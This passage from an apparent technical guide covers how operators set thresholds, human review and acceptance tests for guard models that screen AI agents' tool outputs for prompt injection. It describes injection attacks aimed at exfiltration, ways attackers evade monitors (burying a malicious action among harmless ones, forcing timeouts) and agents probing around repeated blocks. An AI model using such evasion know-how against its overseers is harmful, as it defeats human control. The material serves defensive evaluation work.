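Correcting for the base rate requires an estimate of it, and published evidence covers mainly web pages. In April 2026, Google described searching for indirect injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages. Its researchers searched for typical phrases, had the Gemini model classify the matches and reviewed the results by hand. They found pranks, attempts to make assistants promote a business, instructions meant to keep AI agents away, and a small number of attempts to steal data or delete files. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

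Google gave no absolute rate, so we can't calculate a base rate from the increase. The effect would also be small. If the base rate in the mailbox rose by 32%, the probability that an email scored 0.90 is an attack would go from 0.9% to 1.2%.

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimated that about eight pages per million contain injections. They searched 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 snapshot for 3,963 phrases, checked the matches partly by hand and partly in groups of similar cases, and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages. Only 43% of the matches were real injections. Many of the others were tutorials, documentation or news articles about prompt injection. Google also had difficulty with such false matches.

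At eight per million, a flag from the DeBERTa detector in PIDS-Bench would be right about once in 1,650 times, even if its FPR on web pages were as low as on ordinary prompts. But the true rate for a particular agent could differ greatly from this average, for several reasons:

- The search is a lower bound. It could miss injections that are disguised, not in English or shown only to AI agents, and Common Crawl contains few pages that require a login.
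- The injections were on only 285 of 24.8 million hosts. An agent that regularly visits one of those sites faces a much higher rate, and most agents never visit any of them.
- At least 5,408 of the injections were in HTTP headers, technical data that a server sends along with a page. An agent that receives only the page's text would never read them.
- The purpose matters. After adding results from two other search services, Khodayari and colleagues had 15,387 injections. About 4,100 were meant to protect personal data or copyright and 3,100 to detect bots, while only 13 were aimed at exfiltration. (One injection can have several purposes.)

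The class definitions determine whether a website owner's attempt to stop bots from copying profiles counts as an attack. The answer changes the base rate, so reviewers have to estimate that rate using the same definition of the event as the score's specification.

Neither study covers email. Attackers can choose whom to email, so a company with valuable data may face a far higher attack rate than the web average. The company's own traffic is the best source for estimating that rate.

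### Estimating the rate from a random sample

The simplest method is to draw a random sample of everything the guard model screens, including items it didn't flag, and have reviewers label it. If they find $x$ attacks among $n$ items, the estimated share of attacks is $x/n$. Because attacks are rare, the uncertainty is large. It is commonly calculated with the Wilson interval, which, unlike the simplest formula, gives sensible results when $x$ is small.

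Shire and Kim used it for their label check, where one disagreement in 200 prompts gave a rate of 0.5%, with a 95% interval from 0.1% to 2.8%. A company that found one attack in 200 emails would have the same interval for its base rate. For an email that scored 0.90 on a balanced set, the corrected probability could then be from about 1% to 20%. With three attacks in 3,000 emails, the interval would be 0.03% to 0.29%. If reviewers find none in 3,000, the rate is probably below 0.1%, but it isn't zero.

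Sampling more heavily where attacks are likely makes better use of the reviewers' time. Suppose the company receives 100,000 emails a month and the guard model flags 1,000 of them. Reviewers label random samples from both groups and scale up the results:

| Group | Emails | Labelled | Attacks found | Estimated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 500 | 50 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 99,000 | 2,000 | 1 | about 50 |

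The estimated base rate is 150 in 100,000, or 0.15%. If the reviewers had labelled only flagged emails, they would have missed a third of the estimated attacks. However, the second row is based on a single email, and its 95% interval runs from about 9 to 280 attacks. The reviewers should therefore label more of the emails that the guard model did not flag, starting with those just below the threshold if attacks are more common there. They must then scale up the count from each part separately.

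It is tempting to skip the labelling and work backwards from the number of flags. If a guard model flags a share $f$ of all items, and its recall and FPR are known, the base rate is

$$\pi = \frac{f - \text{FPR}}{\text{recall} - \text{FPR}}$$

This works poorly when attacks are rare. The DeBERTa detector's FPR on ordinary prompts was 1.2%, with a 95% interval from 0.7% to 1.6%. The width of that interval is about nine times a base rate of 0.1%, so a small error in the FPR could double the estimate or make it negative. The FPR may also differ between the test set and the mailbox, as it did between Dolly and ToxicChat. A sudden jump in flags is still a good reason to draw and label a new sample, because only the labels can show whether there are more attacks or the harmless emails have changed.

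## Turning a score into a recommendation

The supplier's email scored 0.93, so the verdict includes a recommendation to block it. That recommendation depends on how much harm a wrongly blocked email would do compared with a missed attack. The comparison belongs in a policy, a written set of harm estimates and thresholds that the operator keeps outside the guard model.

### The threshold for two actions

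The standard rule is to choose the action with the lowest expected cost. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives a threshold from it. Suppose the only actions are allow and block, and correct decisions cost nothing. If an item has a probability $p$ of being an attack, allowing it costs $p\,C_{FN}$ on average, where $C_{FN}$ is the cost of a missed attack. Blocking it costs $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$, where $C_{FP}$ is the cost of a false block. The two are equal at

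$$p^* = \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP} + C_{FN}}$$

and blocking is cheaper above that. If a false block costs 1 and a missed attack costs 200, the threshold is 1/201, or about 0.005. The policy would then block an email that is 99% likely to be harmless. Elkan makes the same point about credit cards: a bank can be right to refuse a large payment that is probably legitimate.

Only the ratio of the costs matters, so any unit will do. For the office agent, suppose a false block causes a delay that costs €5, one in five missed attacks succeeds, and a successful attack costs €5,000 on average. A missed attack then costs €1,000 on average, 200 times as much as a false block. This calculation includes the chance of success and the severity, which the risk score leaves out.

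Elkan warns against measuring costs from different baselines. A security team would make this mistake if it counted the €1,000 both as the cost of a miss and as a saving from each correct block. This double counting would wrongly lower the threshold to 0.0025.

The formula also needs a probability calibrated for the agent's own traffic. If a guard model ranks items well but its scores aren't probabilities, the team can try different thresholds on labelled items and keep the one with the lowest total cost.

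### Adding review as a third action

In 1970, C. K. Chow gave classifiers the option of not deciding. As *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* explains, his rule is to abstain when the expected cost of the best guess is higher than a fixed cost of abstaining. For a guard model, abstaining means sending the item to a person. If a review costs $C_R$ and the reviewer is always right, review is the cheapest action when

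$$\frac{C_R}{C_{FN}} < p < 1 - \frac{C_R}{C_{FP}}$$

*LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), on content moderation, calculates the cost of review as the reviewer's time multiplied by their hourly rate. Ninety seconds at €40 an hour costs €1, or 0.2 on a scale where a false block costs 1. If a missed attack costs 200 on that scale, review starts at 0.2/200 = 0.001 and blocking at 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

| Probability of attack | Cost of allowing | Cost of review | Cost of blocking | Cheapest |
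|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1.00 | allow |
| 0.01 | 2.00 | 0.20 | 0.99 | review |
| 0.50 | 100 | 0.20 | 0.50 | review |
| 0.93 | 186 | 0.20 | 0.07 | block |

Review is worthwhile only if its loss is below 0.995, the loss from the better of the other two actions at the two-action threshold. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) derives a similar break-even point from a whole system's error rates.

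The lower threshold is hard to use. In a mailbox where one email in 1,000 is an attack, a guard model that couldn't tell attacks from ordinary emails would give every email a calibrated score of 0.001, right at the threshold for review. Even with a better model, a team would need thousands of labelled emails to tell a true rate of 0.001 from 0.002. It's sensible to treat this threshold as approximate and monitor the length of the review queue.

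Review queues can get very long. In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) audited their own detector on 5,000 samples, and one configuration sent 68.5% of them to human review. Its false positive rate was 1.51% counting only blocks and 11.70% counting reviews as well. The lower rate is accurate but leaves out most of the work the detector creates.

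### When reviewers miss attacks

Suppose a reviewer misses a share $m$ of attacks but never blocks a harmless item. The expected cost of review rises to $C_R + p\,m\,C_{FN}$, and the band becomes

$$\frac{C_R}{(1-m)\,C_{FN}} < p < \frac{C_{FP} - C_R}{C_{FP} + m\,C_{FN}}$$

With the same costs as before, even a good reviewer changes the upper threshold dramatically.

| Share of attacks the reviewer catches | Review from | Block from |
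|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.0010 | 0.80 |
| 95% | 0.0011 | 0.073 |
| 80% | 0.0013 | 0.020 |
| 50% | 0.0020 | 0.008 |
| 13.6% | never | 0.005 |

Sending a probable attack to a reviewer who may miss it risks a loss of 200 to avoid a false block, which is a loss of 1. If reviewers catch fewer than about 20% of attacks, review is never the action with the lowest expected loss.

The last row comes from a real experiment described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), in which 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent and approved or rejected its commands. Partway through, the researchers replaced one of each tester's approval requests with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, while Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught six of the 116 that the classifier missed, so adding their review to the classifier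 would have helped very little.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and people may be more careful with their own projects than in a test. But its users approve 97% of permission requests in ordinary work. A security analyst who reads ten suspicious emails a day is doing a different job from those users, so a company should measure how often its own reviewers catch attacks by adding known ones to their queue.

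The reviewer can also be a slower model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a fast filter that flagged 8.5% of the harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real actions. A second stage that reasons about each flagged action cut this to 0.4% but raised the share of missed exfiltration attempts in a synthetic test from 1.8% to 5.7%. The second stage caught about 96% of the attempts that reached it, close to the 95% row.

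People also need enough information to judge an approval request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it analysed. In 80 of the reports, users had switched to automatic approval, and in 31 the request showed a command but not what it would do to their files. For the supplier's email, a useful request would show the suspicious paragraph, the outside address and the name of the attached file.

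### When reviewers run out of time

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who gets tired. The reviewer is always right for the first 25 reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%. When a guard sent all 125 of a coding agent's proposed actions for review, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it sent only 64% of the actions.

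Both rates are high partly because Turan chose difficult actions, and the benefit of escalating fewer actions follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. That assumption has some support, since Anthropic's testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. An attacker could exploit this decline. In Turan's simulation, hiding a malicious action behind 50 harmless ones worked 40% of the time against a guard that escalated 88% of routine actions. It never worked against a guard that escalated 26%, although a longer run of harmless actions eventually did.

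If the queue is too long, the team can raise $C_R$ in the policy until the queue fits the available hours. With a perfect reviewer and a review cost of 0.9 instead of 0.2, the band shrinks to between 0.0045 and 0.1. Both allowing and blocking an item in this band have an expected cost of at least 0.9, so a correct review saves the most there. Reviewing the queue from the highest score down would waste time on items that the policy could block at a lower expected cost.

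### Different thresholds for different agents and attacks

The next table shows how the thresholds change with the agent's permissions. It keeps the loss from a false block at 1 and the loss from a review at 0.2, and assumes a reviewer who catches 95% of attacks. The losses from a missed attack are invented.

| What the agent can do | Cost of a missed attack | Review from | Block from |
|---|---|---|---|
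| Read and summarise | 10 | 0.021 | 0.53 |
| Edit files that have a version history | 40 | 0.005 | 0.27 |
| Send email to outsiders | 200 | 0.001 | 0.073 |
| Pay invoices | 2,000 | 0.0001 | 0.008 |

Whether someone can undo an action matters as much as what the action is. Anthropic's coding agent can read files and edit those inside the user's project without a classifier check, partly because a version history lets the user reverse the edits. Commands, web requests and changes outside the project mostly go through the classifier. According to Anthropic's documentation, the classifier blocks the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session by default.

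The harm from a false block also varies, because "block" can mean several things. *SearchInject* (Zhou, Jing and colleagues, 2026) removes suspicious pages from search results and replaces them with the next pages on the list, which had almost no effect on the quality of harmless results. When Anthropic's classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and can try a safer way. If a false block is weighted 0.25 instead of 1 and review is perfect, blocking starts at 0.2 instead of 0.8.

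Threat classes need different thresholds for the same reason. An injection that promotes a product does far less harm than one that steals the customer list, so a 1% chance of exfiltration may justify a review even when a 1% chance of advertising doesn't. Some products already treat categories differently. Cloudflare lets customers choose whether to flag, ignore or block each category of harmful content. Anthropic's classifier is designed never to approve exfiltration, so a user who still wants to send the data has to leave automatic mode or run the command themselves.

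There is also a statistical reason to give each class its own threshold. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that when the probability estimates contain errors, Chow's rule is no longer optimal and per-class thresholds give a better trade-off. Its experiments classified satellite-type sensor images, but the result could also apply to guard models, which may well be better calibrated for injection than for malware.

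The simplest way to combine several classes is to work out a recommendation for each and take the strictest. The false alarms then add up, so five classes that each flag 1% of harmless items could together flag almost 5%.

### Why the score should not include the costs

When a policy holds the costs, two agents can share one guard model, and a change of permissions requires only a new line in a table. If the guard model accounted for the costs itself, for example by returning a higher score when the agent can pay invoices, the score would no longer be the probability of an attack, and it would be out of date whenever an administrator changed the agent's permissions.

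Asking a language model directly for a recommendation has a similar problem, because the model applies a trade-off that the operator can't see. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) had eight models make predictions, such as whether a lender would approve a loan, and decide whether to act on them or ask a person. They told the models how accurate such predictions usually are. GPT-5-mini asked a person half the time when accuracy was 53%, while GPT-5-nano asked half the time when accuracy was 91%. GPT-5-mini's threshold would be right if a mistake were about twice as bad as asking a person, and GPT-5-nano's would be right if a mistake were about 11 times as bad.

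When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told Qwen3.5-9B in the prompt that a mistake carried four times the penalty of asking, its share of correct decisions rose only from 62.0% to 63.9%. Adding extended reasoning raised it to 78.8%. Training the model to do the penalty calculation step by step made its decisions almost perfect, but a policy can do the same calculation in one line of code.

### A budget for false alarms or a cap on missed attacks

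The cost method is best when the team has calibrated scores and can estimate the costs at least roughly. Two other methods need less.

A false-positive budget limits the share of harmless items that the guard model may flag. It suits a team whose main limit is reviewers' time or users' patience, and setting the threshold requires only harmless items, which are easy to collect. The scores don't have to be probabilities. Zhou and colleagues, who don't claim that theirs are, chose the threshold that caught the most malicious pages while removing at most 0.5% of harmless ones. It removed 0.498% of harmless pages in the calibration data and 0.59% to 0.65% on new queries, so even a modest change of data pushed the rate over the budget. The main drawback is that the budget doesn't account for missed attacks. It would stay the same if the agent gained permission to pay invoices, even though a missed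 attack could then do more harm.

A cap on missed attacks does the reverse. It suits an agent for which a single successful attack would be disastrous, or an operator contractually required to catch a certain share of attacks. Setting the cap requires a representative sample of attacks, which is much harder to get, and meeting it may mean blocking a lot of harmless traffic.

A team can set both limits and look for a threshold that meets them. If there isn't one, the team needs a better guard model or an agent with fewer permissions.

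### How many attacks a cap requires

Catching every attack in a small test doesn't prove that a guard model catches every attack. The Clopper–Pearson bound gives the highest miss rate that is still reasonably consistent with the results. If the true miss rate is $R$ and the test attacks are independent, the chance of missing none of $n$ attacks is $(1-R)^n$. For 95% confidence, the bound is the value of $R$ at which this chance is 5%:

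$$(1-R)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad R = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

With 59 attacks, $R$ is 4.95%, so zero misses supports a miss rate below 5%. With 58, it would be just over 5%. If the guard model misses $k$ attacks, the same reasoning uses the chance of $k$ or fewer misses:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} R^i (1-R)^{n-i} = 0.05$$

| Misses in the test | Attacks needed to support a rate below 5% | Below 1% |
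|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

The attacks have to be independent samples of what the agent will face. Fifty-nine rewordings of one template are closer to a single attack.

The bound also applies to false alarms. To support an FPR below 0.5% with 95% confidence, a team with 10,000 harmless items should choose a threshold that flags at most 38 of them, even though 0.5% of 10,000 is 50.

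### CPS and CRISP choose a prompt under a cap

A guard model that outputs only "allow" or "block" has no threshold to adjust, but an operator can change its prompt. In November 2026, Jawad and colleagues introduced two methods for finding a prompt that lets through as many harmless items as possible while keeping the miss rate below a cap.

CPS generates 20 prompts from training data and tests them on separate certification data. It keeps those whose Clopper–Pearson bound is below the cap and picks the one that passes the largest number of harmless items. Testing 20 prompts raises the chance that one qualifies by luck, so CPS divides the permitted 10% chance of error among them, leaving 0.5% each. This makes the test strict enough that, with the 149 attacks in the smaller of the two injection datasets, a prompt can miss at most five (3.4%) and still qualify for a cap of 10%.

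CRISP improves its prompts over up to 20 rounds. In each round, a language model rewrites the best certified prompt to pass more harmless items and the most promising uncertified prompt to catch more attacks. Full access to the certification results would let the search gradually fit the prompts to that data, so CRISP releases only limited information about the results and tightens the confidence level as it uses the data.

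Jawad and colleagues tested the methods on four datasets. BIPIA contains instructions hidden in outside content, and Deepset contains direct injections and jailbreaks. The other two cover responses that reveal a system prompt or private data. The table shows results on unseen test items, with GPT-5.4 mini as the judge (the model that makes the decision). A dash means CPS could not certify any prompt.

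| Dataset | Cap on misses | CPS: missed | CPS: harmless passed | CRISP: missed | CRISP: harmless passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA | 10% | – | – | 1% | 78% |
| BIPIA | 20% | – | – | 14% | 85% |
| BIPIA | 30% | 17% | 86% | 18% | 89% |
| Deepset | 10% | – | – | 4% | 94% |
| Deepset | 20% | 9% | 99% | 5% | 99% |
| Deepset | 30% | 15% | 100% | 9% | 100% |
| System prompts | 30% | 21% | 78% | 8% | 60% |
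| Private data | 30% | 15% | 97% | 22% | 96% |

Every certified prompt stayed below its cap. The original prompt missed 38% of the attacks in BIPIA and passed 93% of the harmless items. In a further check with an older judge, Jawad and colleagues split BIPIA at random 50 times for each of two caps. CRISP certified 99 prompts, and all of them stayed within their caps.

Meeting a cap can still cost more than allowing everything. The CRISP prompt for the 10% cap on BIPIA blocks 22% of harmless items. In a mailbox with one attack per 1,000 emails, and with the costs used above, false blocks alone would cost 0.22 per email, while allowing everything would cost 0.20. An operator would accept this only if a missed attack cost much more than 200.

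The guarantee also holds only if future attacks resemble the calibration sample, and attackers have an incentive to make theirs different. As a partial check, Jawad and colleagues let an attacker try up to 100 variations of each of 30 attacks. With the prompt certified at 10%, no more than 7% of the attacks had at least one variation get through, while with a prompt from an ordinary optimiser the share reached 80%. This is encouraging, but the certificate doesn't cover repeated attempts, and the variations came from a fixed list rather than from someone studying the guard model.

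### When the fields seem to disagree

A verdict can have a score of 0.02 and the class "exfiltration", because the class describes what kind of attack the item would be if it were one. With the thresholds in the table of permissions, the policy sends this item to review if the agent can email outsiders and allows it if the agent can only read. Blocking every item with a severe class, whatever its score, would bring back the false alarms that the score is meant to prevent.

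A score of 0.95 with the class "none" is a contradiction, and so is a score of 0.00 with a threat class and a highlighted paragraph. The policy should treat either case as a fault in the guard model, hold the item, and log both the score and the class.

Verdicts from different screening points can also differ. The supplier's email might score 0.0005 on arrival, while the agent's later attempt to email out the customer list scores 0.70. Averaging the scores would make no sense because they are for different items. The policy should apply the right threshold to each, and the second verdict is enough to stop the agent's email.

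If the guard model's recommendation differs from the policy's, the policy's should take effect. The log should keep both, because frequent disagreement suggests that the guard model weighs the consequences of errors differently from the policy.

### When there is no score

Systems differ in whether they block or allow an action when the check on it fails. Anthropic's coding agent blocks an action that its classifier couldn't evaluate. LiteLLM, a gateway for language models, does the same by default in its integration with the guard PromptGuard, but users can change this. In Jawad and colleagues' experiments, an unreadable answer from the judge counted as "allow". TrueFoundry, another gateway, lets users choose whether to block items on errors, let them through, or only log. It suggests starting with logging, and blocking on errors only when strict compliance requires it.

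The cost method also works during an outage, when there is no score and the best available probability is the base rate. At one attack per 1,000 emails, allowing an unscreened email has an expected cost of 0.2 if the agent can send email, compared with about 1 for blocking it. If the agent pays invoices, the expected cost of allowing the email is 2, so blocking is better. It therefore makes sense to let agents keep reading and drafting during an outage but hold payments and other irreversible actions.

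The base rate is the wrong estimate if the attacker caused the failure, for example with a document long enough to make the guard model time out. One failed item among thousands of successful ones is more suspicious than an outage in which every item fails. The software should retry an isolated failed item, perhaps with a second guard model, and then send it to review. Reviewers can handle a few of these, but not all the traffic during an outage.

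Repeated blocks need a fallback as well, because an agent may keep looking for a way around them. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Anthropic's coding agent goes back to asking its user for approval. If it is running unattended, the process ends.

Some guard models don't return a score, but their measured error rates can be used in place of one. At one attack per 1,000 items, about 7% of the flags from Shire and Kim's DeBERTa detector would be correct. The policy can treat each flag as a 0.07 probability of attack, which is high enough to send the item to a reviewer who catches 95% of attacks. If the agent could pay invoices, the same flag would be enough to block the item.

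## Testing the verdict on an agent's own traffic

A policy depends on the guard model's error rates, and published error rates rarely come from an agent's traffic. Artificial Analysis's *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* compares guard models on 7,232 user prompts but no tool calls. SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology* (2026), a plan for independent product tests, covers indirect injection and false alarms but leaves out standalone firewalls for agents. A company that runs an agent therefore has to test the guard model on its own traffic.

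### The acceptance test, step by step

The team first collects harmless tool outputs by running typical tasks on a copy of the company's systems. It saves each output exactly as the guard model would receive it, along with the task it belongs to. Real emails are better than invented ones, but someone should first read the highest-scoring ones to find any attacks, which would otherwise count as false alarms.

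Next, the team adds attacks of all five classes in places where outsiders can write, such as email bodies, calendar entries and attachments. The set also needs proposed tool calls, because some exfiltration is visible only in the agent's actions. The team must also decide how to label an attack the agent ignores. According to *AgentDrift* (2026), two earlier projects, AgentDoG and R-Judge, label such a run safe. That makes sense for judging the agent's behaviour, but the office agent's risk score counts an attack whether or not it would succeed.

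The team then divides the items into a development set, for fitting the calibration and choosing thresholds, and a final set that nobody uses until the end. It should split the items by task and by source of attack, because splitting them individually will put rewordings of the same template in both sets.

Finally, the team runs the guard model once on the final set, with the thresholds fixed. The results might look like this (the values are invented):

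| Result on the final set | Value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless outputs flagged (FPR) | 20 of 2,000 (1.0%) | 0.6% to 1.5% |
| Attacks caught (recall) | 185 of 200 (92.5%) | 88% to 95% |
| Harmless tasks blocked | 18 of 500 (3.6%) | 2.3% to 5.6% |
| Caught attacks given the right class | 113 of 185 (61%) | 54% to 68% |

About 9% of this set are attacks, compared with perhaps 0.1% of real traffic, so to check calibration the team can first use the base-rate correction to convert the scores to the set's mix, then compare them with the labels. Weighting the items to match real traffic would work badly because each harmless output would count about 100 times as much as each attack, and one harmless output with a high score could decide the result. After release, the team should check the high scores again on flagged items that reviewers have labelled.

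A flag can also come too late. *ASEval* (2026) counts an agent run as detected if the guard model flags any turn that contains an injection, but warns that the harmful action may still go ahead. Even by this lenient measure, Qwen3Guard detected only 3.3% to 17.8% of harmful runs. The test log should record whether each flag came before the action it was meant to prevent.

### Fifteen guard models on tool outputs

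*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Zhuowen Liu, October 2026) follows much of this procedure. It compares fifteen guard models on three public benchmarks. It also tests two judges, general language models that read the user's request and a tool output and decide whether the output contains instructions that go beyond the request.

Two of the benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, simulate agents at work and include the correct tool calls for each task. Liu ran those calls directly, without a language model, so every output was harmless by construction. This produced 339 outputs from 97 AgentDojo tasks and 1,533 from 675 τ-bench tasks.

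Liu then planted attacks, repeated the same calls and labelled an output as injected if it differed from the clean version. Searching outputs for the attack's text had failed because AgentDojo wraps long lines when it formats them. τ-bench has no built-in places for attacks, so Liu put them in product names, which a marketplace seller could write. The third benchmark, BIPIA, hides instructions in emails, tables and answers about code.

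The first two columns of results use each guard model's default threshold. The other three show the share of attacks caught at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Guard model | AgentDojo: harmless outputs flagged | AgentDojo: tasks blocked | AgentDojo: caught | τ-bench: caught | BIPIA: caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
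| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Qualifire Sentinel | 0.9% | 3.1% | 61.1% | 21.9% | 4.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 60.9% | 60.8% | 31.7% |
| TestSavant | 3.2% | 10.3% | 27.8% | 24.5% | 16.3% |
| JasperLS | 78.5% | 97.9% | 23.4% | 18.7% | 4.9% |
| Sentinel v2 | 2.1% | 7.2% | 20.8% | 68.7% | 20.2% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 28.9% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
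| Prompt Guard 1 | 31.9% | 53.6% | 9.5% | 2.9% | 36.0% |
| ProtectAI v2-small | 12.1% | 34.0% | 7.6% | 30.1% | 1.4% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v1 | 3.5% | 12.4% | 0.7% | 23.3% | 0.4% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| Judge (Qwen2.5-7B) | – | – | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% |
| Judge (Llama-3.1-8B) | – | – | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

PIGuard has the best result on BIPIA and one of the worst on AgentDojo. At its default threshold, it catches 73.1% of the AgentDojo attacks but also flags 20% of the harmless outputs. When the threshold is raised enough to cut false alarms to 1%, it misses almost every attack.

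Both versions of Prompt Guard 2 raise hardly any false alarms on either agent benchmark and catch 58% to 69% of the attacks. They do much worse on BIPIA. Meta's narrow definition of an attack may explain part of the difference, because AgentDojo's templates openly tell the model to change what it is doing, while many of BIPIA's instructions look like ordinary requests.

Liu chose each 1% threshold on the same harmless outputs used to measure it, which favours the guard models and makes some results unstable. On AgentDojo, 1% of the 585 harmless outputs is about six, and a few high-scoring outputs gave the Llama judge's 55.3% result a 95% interval from 26.6% to 75.2%.

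### Flagged outputs and blocked tasks

In this study, a task counts as blocked if the guard model flags any of the task's harmless outputs. AgentDojo tasks have 3.5 outputs on average, so the share of blocked tasks is usually much higher than the share of flagged outputs. ProtectAI v2 has a false alarm rate of 30.1% per output. If false alarms were independent, it would block $1 - 0.699^{3.5}$, or about 71%, of tasks. It actually blocked 69.1%.

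The two measures can also rank guard models differently. Prompt Guard 1 flags slightly more outputs than ProtectAI v2 but blocks fewer tasks (53.6%), because its false alarms are concentrated in fewer tasks. Users notice blocked tasks, so an acceptance test should report both measures.

### Which results carry over to another benchmark

Zhuowen Liu compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, a correlation that is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of guard models, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. (It has no connection with τ-bench.)

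| Rankings compared | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|
| Attacks caught, BIPIA and AgentDojo | 0.01 |
| Attacks caught, AgentDojo and τ-bench | 0.28 |
| Attacks caught, BIPIA and τ-bench | 0.31 |
| Harmless outputs flagged, AgentDojo and τ-bench | 0.67 |

Only the last correlation is statistically significant. With fifteen guard models, a correlation of 0.3 could reflect a weak relationship or chance, so a team can't rely on detection rankings to carry over, though the study doesn't prove that they never do. False alarms are more predictable, but only from one set of tool outputs to another. For example, ProtectAI v2 flags 1.2% of ordinary business emails but 66.9% of τ-bench's harmless outputs.

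Liu looked for the cause in the training data. PIGuard's published training set contains 1,116 BIPIA inputs, including 65 of the 75 text attacks in BIPIA's training half. It contains none of the attacks in the test half, which supplied the results above. Using just the test-half attacks lowered PIGuard's recall only from 97.9% to 95.1%, because both halves came from the same generator and were inserted into the same kinds of text. A final set made this way contains attacks that the guard model wasn't trained on, but they are too similar to its training attacks to show how it handles unfamiliar ones.

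PIGuard's training data also included 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts. When the attacks appeared in tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of those it had trained on and 55.8% of the others. Horizon-Labs, which led on both agent benchmarks, had trained on instructions hidden in documents and tool responses. Liu checked five of its training sources and found no overlap with the benchmarks. Liu concludes that a guard model works best on inputs that have the same form as its training data. The results fit this explanation, but only these two guard models had enough published data to audit. The search could find only exact copies, and the τ-bench comparison includes only nine attacks that were new to PIGuard.

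Format affects false alarms too. Removing the field names from AgentDojo's outputs cut PIGuard's FPR from 20.0% to 6.7% with almost no loss of recall at the default threshold. Sheltron accepts a tag for a text's source, and labelling τ-bench outputs as tool results instead of "other" cut its FPR from 85.6% to 4.4%. A team that tests with one format and deploys with another may get very different results.

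Recall also depends on the kind of attack. Some BIPIA attacks inject an unrelated but harmless task. PIGuard caught 93% of these, Prompt Guard 1 caught 39%, and no other approach caught more than 20%. AgentDojo has no attacks of this kind, so testing on it doesn't measure this gap. Attackers who adapt to a guard model lower its recall, so recall on fixed attacks is an upper bound.

### Good ranking can fail at a strict threshold

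*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, by Akinrele and Gowda (May 2026), shows that a detector's overall ranking score is a poor predictor of its recall at a strict threshold. They trained several detectors on 694 prompts and tested them on two unfamiliar datasets. One mixes attacks with harmless prompts that contain words typical of attacks, and the other is a larger, more conventional injection benchmark.

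| Test set | Detector | AUROC | Caught at 1% FPR | Caught at 10% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack-like harmless prompts | word frequencies | 0.92 | 23% | 75% |
| Attack-like harmless prompts | DeBERTa | 0.88 | 35% | 64% |
| Conventional | RoBERTa | 0.84 | 10% | 47% |
| Conventional | text embeddings | 0.80 | 6% | 41% |

On the first set, the word-frequency detector has a higher AUROC and catches more attacks at an FPR of 10%, but DeBERTa catches more at 1%. That set has only 339 harmless prompts, so the 1% limit allows at most three false alarms, and DeBERTa's result varied widely between training runs. The conventional set has 1,993 harmless prompts and gives steadier figures.

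Akinrele and Gowda also tested LLM Guard, a ready-made toolkit that uses ProtectAI v2. At an FPR of 1%, it caught none of the attacks in the first set but caught more in the conventional set than their own best detector.

They blame much of the failure at strict thresholds on poor calibration, but say they did not measure calibration directly. Recalibrating the scores would not have changed these figures, because recall at a given FPR depends only on the order of the scores.

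Similarly, in Zhuowen Liu's results, giving Sheltron the user's request raised its AUROC on AgentDojo from 0.86 to 0.91 but cut recall at an FPR of 1% from 20.1% to 9.0%. A team that chose between the two versions by AUROC would have picked the one with lower recall at that FPR.

### Reading a class confusion table

The invented acceptance test included 40 attacks of each class. In the next table, rows show the class that reviewers chose as primary, and columns show what the guard model logged.

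| Reviewers' class | Injection | Jailbreak | Exfiltration | Malware | Social engineering | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | **34** | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Jailbreak | 12 | **25** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Exfiltration | 22 | 0 | **14** | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Malware | 9 | 1 | 2 | **26** | 0 | 2 |
| Social engineering | 18 | 0 | 2 | 0 | **14** | 6 |

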